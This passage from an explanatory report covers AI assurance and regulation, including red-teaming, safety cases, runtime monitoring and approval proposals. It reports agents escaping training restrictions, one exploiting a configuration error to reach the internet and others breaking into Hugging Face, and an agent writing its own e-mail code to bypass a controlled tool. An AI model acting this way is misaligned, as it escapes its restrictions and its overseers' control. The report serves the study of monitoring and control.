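If 1,000 trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent, or 3 divided by 1,000. If the true rate were higher, the chance of 1,000 clean trials would have been below 5 per cent. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0.

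Suppose the office picks 1,000 of last year's suspensions at random, investigates each one, and finds that every claimant got her letter. It can then say with 95 per cent confidence that the letter failed to arrive in at most 0.3 per cent of last year's suspensions. If there were 200,000 suspensions, up to 600 people could still have lost their money without warning.

The limit applies only to cases like those in the sample. A million clean tests with Csmith would give a limit of 0.0003 per cent for the kind of program that Csmith generates. The 2011 version never generated programs with text strings, fractional numbers or functions that call themselves, so the limit would not apply to programs that use them.

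Trials should also count only if the failure could have happened in them. If the airline agent made only three bookings in fifty clean conversations, a rule about bookings had only three chances to fail. Three clean trials give an upper limit of 63 per cent on the failure rate, which is almost no information, whereas fifty would give a limit of about 6 per cent. (The 3/n shortcut does not work for numbers as small as three.)

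The calculation does not work for deliberate attacks, because neither red-teamers nor real attackers choose their attempts at random. A thousand red-team attempts may be variations on one idea. If one wording in a million gets past a gate, random users will almost never find it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and tell others. Attackers also change their methods after each repair. We therefore cannot calculate a failure rate from 1,000 failed attacks, even if the team is highly skilled.

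The airline experiment shows how much a clean result depends on the attacker. The fixed script found no violations of 19 of the 20 policies, but the trained auditor got the same agent to break at least 10 of those 19. The test environment also matters. Testers assumed it was isolated from the outside world, and that assumption failed in several incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026.

When a red team finds no failure, its report should describe the attempts as well as count them. For example, the testers might write, "Five testers with caseworker accounts spent two weeks trying to suspend a claimant whose letter had not arrived, and failed." The office then knows which assumption they attacked, what access they had and how long they tried. It can also see what remains untested, such as an attack by someone who works for the printing contractor.

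## Deciding on release and checking again after changes

Once the benefits office has a checked model, a proof and a red team's report, an official still has to decide whether the rules may go live. That decision is easier to make, and to defend afterwards, if the office has settled in advance what each stage must deliver and who answers for it. One workable procedure for the benefit case looks like this:

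| Stage | Begins when | Output | Ends when | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The policy is final | Each requirement in English and as a formula, with a list of assumptions | A lawyer accepts every requirement after seeing traces that it allows and forbids | The lawyer and the official in charge of the policy |
| Model checking | The specification has its signatures | Results, with the number of cases and steps searched | Every property holds at the agreed size and passes the vacuity tests | The modeller and an engineer who did not build the model |
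| Proof | Small instances produce no more counterexamples | Theorems, their assumptions, and evidence that the code matches the model | The proof checker accepts the theorems, or the budget runs out | The proof engineer and a second reader of the theorems |
| Red-teaming | Nobody is changing the release version any more | Findings and a description of the attempts | The agreed time is over and no serious finding remains open | The head of the red team, who does not report to the project manager |
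| Decision | All the documents above are complete | Release, limited release or refusal | The official has given written reasons | An official who answers for wrongful suspensions |

The proof stage ends when a proof succeeds or the budget runs out, since a proof may never succeed. If the budget runs out first, the office can still release the rules based on the model checking, provided it states the limits of the search. It can also narrow the release to fit those limits, for example by leaving households with more than three claimants to caseworkers. The red team's time should be fixed in advance so that the project manager can't end the attacks after the first week without a new finding.

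Which steps have to be repeated depends on where the mistake is. If it is in the upload code, the programmers fix it and repeat the comparison between code and model. If the model is missing an outside event, the modeller adds it, and the search and the proof both have to be run again. If a requirement is wrong, the procedure restarts from the first row. After any of these repairs, the red team also has to repeat the attacks that might now work, because its earlier attempts tested a different version.

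Signing a release can become a formality. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, warn that a person who has to approve an agent's actions may rubber-stamp them when there is a lot of context to read and little time. An official who has to sign a release with a 2,000-page file is in much the same position.

### Which method to use first

People often list the methods as proof, model checking and red-teaming, which is a poor order for running them. It ranks them by how much a pass covers, from every case down to the cases somebody tried. Suppose a search takes a day, a proof takes thirty, and there is an even chance that the draft rules contain a fault the search would find. An office that searches first learns of any such fault after a day. If it starts with the proof instead, it has an even chance of spending weeks trying to prove a false statement,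 and it runs that risk again each time it redrafts the rules.

*Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* recommends another low-effort step before a proof, testing the property on huge numbers of random inputs. If the test fails, either the code or the property is wrong, and either error is worth correcting before attempting the proof.

Other orders sometimes make sense. The engineers who examined ACAS X had to prove their safety condition first, because until then they had nothing to compare the advice table with. A short red-team exercise before modelling can also help. An afternoon with caseworkers might reveal that they accept paper documents, which the modeller would otherwise leave out. A full exercise at that point would waste skilled attackers' time on faults that a search finds in seconds. AI agents that write proofs reduce the effort saved by settling the rules before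 proving anything, but people still have to read each new theorem, so settling the rules first remains sensible.

### Three passes from one specification

A specification might only require the office to send a letter when the law requires the claimant to receive it. The search, the proof and a red team working from that specification could then all pass the rules, but their results would not be evidence about what the law requires.

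Suppose an automated decision system has one serious fault, and model checking, proof and red-teaming each miss faults in the rules or the code 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another. All three would miss a fault there once in 1,000 times. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the fault is in the specification they share, where none of them can detect it, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 10 per cent. Adding a fourth method that uses the same specification would hardly change this figure.

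The usual remedy is to divide the work among three people. One writes the rules, a second writes the properties directly from the statute without seeing the rules, and a third plans attacks from complaints and court decisions without seeing the properties. If the second person takes "notify" to mean that the claimant must get the letter, but the first did not, the model checker returns a counterexample and the office learns that two careful people read the law differently.

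Programmers have long used this remedy, with separate teams writing different programs for the same task. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, report that careful experiments found such programs do not fail independently, because some inputs are hard for everybody. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 uses, the chance that both fail on the same use is generally higher than one in a million. Separation still seems to help. Airbus flight control systems that use diverse software had apparently had no critical failures by 2012, but such experience does not show how much separation helps a particular system.

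In a benefits office, the hard inputs are ambiguous phrases in the law. The researchers who built NOMOS made the same mistake about cabin upgrades in their handwritten rules as their compiler did. Having separate authors also doesn't help if all three rely on the same mistaken memo from head office or ask the same language model for a first draft.

The office can reduce the problem further by testing the specification itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* describes how projects that formally defined the C programming language compared their definitions with the behaviour of many existing compilers. The office could check its properties in the same way against cases that tribunals have already decided. The lawyer would review every disagreement, but past cases cannot settle a question that no tribunal has considered.

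### Combining proof and testing in one number

Littlewood and Rushby call software "possibly perfect" if it is so simple, and its makers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may never have a critical failure. They judge failure against what the requirement should have been, so a valid proof from a wrong specification does not make software perfect. Nobody can be certain that software is perfect, so an assessor gives perfection a probability, which failure-free trials can raise. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues model this change in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* using Bayesian methods, which revise a starting belief as evidence comes in.

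In the simplest version, let p be the probability before testing that the software has no fault, and let q be the probability that a faulty version fails on any one use. Perfect software always passes n random trials. Faulty software passes them all with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. After n clean trials, the probability of no fault is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ)

If a faulty version fails once in 1,000 uses, it has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 trials by luck. Starting from p = 0.5, the result is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37), or 0.73. Starting from 0.9, it is 0.96. The result also depends heavily on q:

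| A faulty version fails once in | After 1,000 clean trials, from 0.5 | After 1,000 clean trials, from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 uses | Above 0.999 | Above 0.999 |
| 1,000 uses | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 uses | 0.52 | 0.91 |

Unlike testing alone, the combined figure supports a claim about the chance of a full year with no wrongful suspensions. With 200,000 suspensions a year, a version that fails once in 1,000 uses is practically certain to fail, so that chance is about 0.73 or 0.96, depending on the starting belief. The 3/n limit from the same trials would still allow 600 wrongful suspensions a year.

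The weak point is the starting belief. Littlewood and Rushby would base it on how much of the system the analysis covered, how complex the design is, and how much the assessor trusts the tools. They consider a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for suitable software, but concede that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* instead bases the starting belief on the operating record of similar earlier systems.

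There are good reasons to distrust either kind of figure. Littlewood and Rushby themselves note that a development process which works well on average tells an assessor little about one particular product. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in all three verified systems they examined, and testing with Csmith found some in CompCert, a verified compiler. Many of those bugs might not count as critical failures, but a starting belief of 0.9 for a whole system, including the unproved code around the proof, looks generous. In Britain, assessors commonly impose a "claim limit" and will not accept a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any system, whatever the calculation gives.

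An office can check whether the choice of starting probability matters by doing the calculation from both 0.5 and 0.9. If only one result would justify release, it can run more trials. With q at 1 in 1,000, 5,000 clean trials bring both results above 0.99. But a single critical failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero. The repaired software is a new version, so its count of clean trials starts again.

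The idea of possible perfection came from a nuclear power station. Sizewell B in England has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One is software of about 100,000 lines, too complex for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler. For such a pair, Littlewood and Rushby derived an upper limit on the probability that both fail when the reactor needs shutting down:

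c + (1 − c) × f × i

Here f is the probability that the complex system fails on a random occasion, i is the probability that the simple one is imperfect, and c is the probability that both share a fault, such as a misunderstood requirement. Multiplying f by i is valid because the simple system is either imperfect or not, and a hard case does not make imperfection more likely. The calculation cautiously assumes that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does. With c at 1 in 100,000, f at 1 in 1,000 and i at 1 in 100, the limit is about 2 in 100,000, and half of that comes from c.

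An AI agent behind a policy gate is a similar pair. Suppose the agent proposes a wrongful suspension in 1 per cent of cases, there is a 5 per cent chance that the gate has a fault, and there is a 1 per cent chance that both rest on a misreading of the law. The limit is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1.05 per cent. A proof that cut the gate's 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent would lower the limit only to about 1.001 per cent. The office would do better to pay for a second legal opinion, because the possible misreading accounts for almost all of the limit. The formula applies only to ordinary cases that arrive at random, not to cases chosen by an attacker.

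It also assumes that the assessor's doubts about the two parts are separate. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that in practice they won't be. An assessor who sees the agent misread the policy will start to doubt the gate as well. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by making c larger than shared faults alone would justify.

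### The safety case

By this point the office's assumptions are spread over a model, a set of theorems, a red-team report and a calculation. A safety case brings them together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the benefit rules, the main claim might be that nobody loses her payment before a letter about the current request has reached her. It rests on three smaller claims:

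| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | How the office watches the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software never suspends anyone without a recorded delivery | Proof, and comparison of the code with the model | Every suspension goes through this software | Compare stopped payments with the software's log each day |
| A recorded delivery means that the letter arrived | Investigation of 1,000 past cases | Officials still check before they confirm | Telephone a random sample of claimants each month |
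| The law requires no more than delivery | A lawyer's opinion | Neither the act nor the case law has changed | Have the lawyer review every amendment and tribunal decision |

Someone who opposes the release can now point to a row and explain what is wrong with it. In the Australian cancellations, the third row is the one that would have failed in 2022.

AI companies have begun to adopt safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In 2025, company policies contained parts of a safety case. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), called for an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness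 Framework*, an internal advisory group recommended safeguards, the company's leadership accepted or rejected the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversaw the decisions.

OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026, after several incidents in which its agents had escaped their restrictions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, called a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people would review each safety case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for a run would be held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. The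 Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only such training, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

By November the practice had spread within OpenAI. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

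OpenAI says it is still building towards safety cases, and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. One reason is that, without a precise specification of good behaviour, most of the evidence has to come from tests and monitoring. For example, Apollo Research, one of four outside assessors that OpenAI engaged in November, will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If monitors could not detect that reasoning, finding no subversion in tests or internal use would be much weaker evidence.

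The assessors' independence is also limited. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

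### Rechecking after a change

A good safety case also makes it easier to see what a change affects, because each piece of evidence stands next to the claim it supports. In the benefit case, the main kinds of change have quite different consequences:

| What changes | What still stands | What the office has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | The specification, if the law is the same | Every property, the proof, the comparison with the code, and related attacks |
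| The law | Possibly nothing | Everything, starting with the specification |
| The data, such as a new source of addresses | Theorems about the model | Checks that the records match the facts, and measured error rates |
| The language model inside the agent | The proof about the gate, which covers any agent | Every test and attack that involved the agent's own choices |
| The agent's tools | The proof about the gate, for calls that pass through it | A check that each new tool passes through the gate, and new rules for it |

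Changes to the language model are likely to be the most frequent. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that in 2025 OpenAI planned to use automated tests to keep up with frequent model updates, and to conduct in-depth reviews as well. A benefits office that rents its model from such a company may not learn of every update, so it should record the version it tested and insist on being told about changes.

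Some changes happen without a new release. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that can write code and creates its own function for sending e-mail, bypassing the e-mail tool that its rules control. The proof about the gate is still valid, but some actions no longer pass through it. The office can discover this only by watching the system in use.

Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check claims from the safety case, such as how fuel should be distributed among an aircraft's tanks, and not repeat the detailed requirements of a component. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby explain that the computer controlling the fuel transfer was giving correct commands but could not transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel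 level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. In the benefits office, a monitor that checks the log for "notice sent" before each suspension only repeats the gate's own test. Counting the claimants who phone to ask why their money has stopped would be more informative.

False alarms can be dangerous as well. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor had triggered a reset because it treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as designed, but its designers had chosen a poor sign of a fault and a drastic response to it. In the benefits office, a false alarm that halts all new suspensions costs some money but lets claimants keep their income, while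 one that halts all payments is worse than most of the faults the alarm might detect.

OpenAI's monitors caught a failed assumption in September 2026, when a model in training that should have had no internet access used a configuration error to get out. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of July's attack on Hugging Face, and the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. The replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI already knew what that attack looked like. The Insider reports that the company can now stop a model within 35 seconds of deciding to, and that frontier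 research models cannot run while the stopping system is down.

### How aviation handles the same questions

Aircraft makers have worked with staged evidence of this kind for decades. DO-178C, the main standard for software in airliners, sets stricter objectives for software whose failure could have worse consequences. At the strictest levels, someone other than the author has to do much of the verification. The standard also calls for engineers to analyze each later change and verify again whatever it could affect.

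Testing alone cannot establish the reliability that airliners need. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about 10 million flight hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, each with ten possible catastrophic failures, and none of these should happen in the life of the fleet, each failure may occur at most about once in a billion hours. No test programme can run that long. Littlewood and Rushby therefore argue that the work done under the standard's predecessor, DO-178B, is best understood as evidence that the software may be perfect. They also note that aviation guidelines allow a complex system to have a moderate level of assurance if a simple monitor with the highest level checks it, which is similar to a gate checking an AI agent.

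DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, lets a maker use model checking or proof for some objectives that would otherwise require reviews or tests. The maker must show that the notation has an exact meaning and that the method never reports a false property as true, and must write down and justify every assumption. Some tests on the real hardware are still required, because analysing the software cannot show how the finished computer behaves.

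The avionics company Rockwell Collins worked in a similar way before the supplement appeared. Its engineers model checked the software that decides which information appears on which cockpit screen, including after a component fails. They wrote 563 properties, found 98 errors in early versions, and by the end of the project were rechecking every property after each design change. To claim credit for such results today, a maker must also show that the model checker is trustworthy, unless someone checks its output by other means. This matters because tools can have bugs, as Fonseca and colleagues found.

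## Proposals and laws for approval of AI systems before release

Under approval regulation, nobody may release a product until an authority has accepted evidence about it. For example, an airliner may not carry passengers until an aviation authority has accepted the maker's evidence that it is safe. The official who releases the benefit rules, by contrast, works for the office that wrote them. People have proposed approval regulation for AI since at least 2017, often modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before companies may sell it. By December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union had adopted approval regulation for the most capable AI models.

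### What the proposals would require

Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, made the best-known early proposal in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He wanted a new federal agency to review dangerous algorithms before they reach the market, because lawsuits and prosecutions usually come after the harm. He compares black-box algorithms to complex drugs in a passage quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The comparison suits a language model better than it suits the six benefit rules, which anyone can read.

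Later proposals were mostly about large general-purpose models. In *Safe before sale* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop drew on the FDA's oversight of medical devices to argue that developers should have to show that their models are safe. In the same year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended to a US Senate subcommittee creating an agency to license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could withdraw licences. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, and independent experts would audit the results.

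*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) gives a detailed plan for approving AI systems, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A model enters the process if its developer plans to train it with more than a set amount of computation.

| Stage | What the developer does | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Describes the model, the timetable and the expected growth in its capabilities | Verifies the agreed safety and security measures, then authorises training |
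| During training | Plans experiments to show that the model meets each requirement | Monitors the training and lists the requirements for legal release |
| After training | Carries out the experiments | Verifies the results and compares them with the requirements |
| Release and afterwards | Keeps to the conditions and maintains the safety measures | Issues a "deployment card" that states the conditions |

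The list of requirements, which Salvador calls the certification basis, serves the same purpose as the specification of the benefit rules, and a requirement missing from either would be equally harmful. He identifies five main challenges: writing a specific and complete list, designing reliable experiments for each requirement, stopping companies from using unapproved models internally, finding a better filter than the amount of computation, and keeping the cost of regulation down.

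Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind modern AI, brought the idea of approving AI systems before release to a wider audience on a podcast in October 2026. He said that a company with a new drug has to convince the FDA, which takes about a billion dollars' worth of work. He called this "the very least we should have for AI", according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

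His request in November was more specific. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes him as telling the Guardian that, before releasing a model, companies should give "very good statistical evidence to an independent authority" that it does more good than harm. He used thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, as an example of what happens when companies release a product first and people have to sue them later. Tom's Guide describes the authority he wants as a US federal agency, while Libnanews' *AI* describes it as an international body.

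Hinton's test is harder to pass than a safety test alone, because a developer would also have to measure the good its model does. A proof about the benefits office's policy gate would not meet it, because the office would need evidence that automating suspensions does claimants more good than harm.

### Lessons instead of a plan, and the case against licensing

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that is critical of the AI industry, thinks the FDA offers useful lessons but not a plan to copy. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It is cautious mainly because a regulator would have to identify the possible harms in advance, and general-purpose models may have too many uses for that to be possible. It suggests that how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system may be a better guide for such models.

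The institute thinks FDA-style review works best for a particular application, where people can state the product's purpose and test whether it works. The benefit rules fit this description well because they have one purpose, a statute defines what they must do, and past cases show what can go wrong. The institute also distinguishes the users of a system, here the benefits office, from the people it is used on, here the claimants. A regulator that asked only whether the office was satisfied might approve software that saves staff time by wrongly suspending claimants' benefits.

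Drug companies comply with the FDA because they cannot sell a drug until the agency approves it. The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's power falls considerably once a drug is on the market, and that large technology companies can treat fines as an ordinary cost. This is a good argument for requiring approval before release, but it does little to show which evidence the regulator should accept.

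Opponents of licensing think that delaying AI products would do more harm than the products themselves. In *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argue that requiring approval before release would lead to technological stagnation and threaten America's lead in computing. Their argument is strongest against a scheme that covers all AI applications, since a small company could wait months for permission to sell a harmless product. It is weaker against Salvador's plan, which would cover only a few very expensive models. But Salvador acknowledges that a threshold based on computation would also cover some safe models.

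Another worry is that licensing would protect dominant companies, because they can best afford the paperwork. Supporters of regulation share this concern. The AI Now Institute calls the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles limit competition, and asks whether a licensing scheme Microsoft had lobbied for would favour established companies.

In May 2026, David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, argued that the government should strengthen the country's computer systems instead of restricting its AI developers. He expected Chinese and other models to have advanced hacking abilities within six months, whatever American companies did. He was right that American approval would not stop a foreign government from using its own model. However, the government could both strengthen defences and require approval, and his argument does not address accidents caused by American models.

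### From "FDA drug" to a voluntary order

The White House compared AI models to drugs in 2026, then largely dropped the comparison. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that new AI models might go through a review "just like an FDA drug". The government was already testing some models by agreement with their developers. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that a centre within the Commerce Department had nominally carried out 40 evaluations before release. On 5 May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it soon removed the details from its website.

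Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed the signing that day. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and that it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had each spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Görgen's summary of Washington Post reporting.

The draft was much weaker than Hassett's comparison suggested. Participation was voluntary, and participating companies would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before launch. Although the draft already contained a clause against reading it as authority for compulsory licensing, Sacks worried that the reviews might become compulsory later.

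Trump signed the order on 2 June. Accounts differ on how much it had changed from the May version. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes it as narrower, while Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the two texts nearly identical. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) finds two notable differences. The signed order cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult. Some people in the industry had wanted only 14 days.

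The full text is in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of its instructions are to government agencies and concern the defence of computer systems. For example, the Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the repairs. Section 3 deals with new AI models and gave the agencies 60 days to do two things:

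- Develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are above it.
- Design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help to choose those partners.

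The order does not require developers to submit models, and it gives the government no power to stop a release because of a test result. The tests also cover only hacking ability, so a model could stay below the threshold and still be very bad at deciding benefit cases or help someone make a biological weapon.

Under the order, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An agency therefore cannot rely on that section to set up such a scheme, but the clause does not prevent Congress from passing a licensing law. Sacks said that the order forbids a new licensing scheme, which is a broader claim than the text supports.

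Görgen objects that choosing the NSA departs further from the FDA model than the postponement did. The FDA is a civilian agency, the public can comment on its proposed rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court, while the NSA's evaluations are secret. He wrote this about the draft, but it also applies to the signed order, because the tests are still classified and the NSA's director still makes the decision. Attackers might learn something from published tests, but secrecy also prevents outside engineers from repeating them. Those engineers can replay a model checker's counterexample or run a proof checker themselves.

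A voluntary review can still affect what companies do. The law firm Skadden advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans, and wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the framework could become a basis for more substantial federal oversight. By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, thought a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, the administration's practice has moved closer to requiring approval than the order's wording does.

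### What developers must do now

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to Libnanews's summary, developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. They don't need a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

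In the United States, the binding duties come from state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risks and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessment. They must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. An Illinois law requires audits.

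The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It has four layers:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
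- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The auditor assesses whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This audit covers the company's safeguards and does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A monitor could work as intended and still miss a danger it wasn't designed to detect. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass quite different audits.

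The ban on unintended hacking is close to a safety property, but an engineer could not check it without a list of the systems the model may enter and the actions it may take there. The accord leaves that list to each company. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

| Measure | Force | Main demand on developers |
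|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Testing, including adversarial testing |
| California's transparency act | Binding | Disclosure |
| Illinois's audit law | Binding | Audit |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Testing of hacking abilities, with early government access |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and external audit |

Article 55, the executive order and the accord do not mention formal verification, but a company could still use it. A proof that every tool call passes through a policy gate would be good evidence for an auditor under the accord, and it could support a European developer's claim to have reduced a risk. The proof could not replace the adversarial tests that Article 55 requires. Aviation regulators have gone further, since DO-333 sets out when a proof or a model checking result can replace a test.

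These three measures would also not bind the benefits office, because they apply to companies that develop frontier models and the office only rents one. The developer could evaluate its model, pass an audit and publish the results without anyone checking whether the office suspends the right people.

### Bills before Congress

Several American bills would go further. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, in September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. By early December, Hashim and colleagues considered three proposals on frontier AI to be serious: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave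 stronger state laws in force.

Of the three, the MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, is closest to FDA drug approval, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a broader scheme, under which AI companies would need a public charter to operate. Companies would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government test facilities and obtain federal approval for them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that her proposal is a framework, not yet a bill, and does not define "AI company".

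The AI Kill Switch Act would regulate models after release rather than before it. It would require developers of the most expensive commercial systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it probably would not have covered that attack, which began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties.

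A law that required approval only before public release would have the same gap. Salvador's plan would handle it better because the regulator's control begins before training. The plan would still depend on companies following the rules for internal use, which he lists among the main difficulties.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will try to pass limits on AI, perhaps with some Republican support. Trump has opposed anything that could slow the industry, and he can veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

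## How far the pipeline resembles staged drug approval

The office can put the benefit rules through model checking, proof and red-teaming without affecting any claimants, whereas a drug reaches the market after a series of trials, most of which involve more people than the one before. This difference is a problem for people who want the government to approve AI systems the way the FDA approves drugs, because they assume that makers can test the two in similar ways.

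### How a drug gets approved

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. These studies are usually small, according to an overview from the University of Florida, but they must provide detailed information on doses and toxicity. The company then asks the FDA for permission to test the drug on people. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, this request must include the animal results, details of how the company makes the drug, and a plan for each trial. The agency has 30 days to review the application.

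| Stage | People | Length | What researchers want to learn | Share of drugs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | None | Varies | Whether the drug is safe enough to try on people | Not given |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy | Several months | How much the body tolerates, and the immediate side effects | 47% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Early signs of benefit, and more side effects | 28% |
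| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug helps, and its rarer or slower side effects | 55% |
| FDA review | None | Varies | Whether the evidence justifies selling the drug | 92% |
| Phase 4, after approval | Several thousand patients | Varies | Harms that the earlier trials missed | Not applicable |

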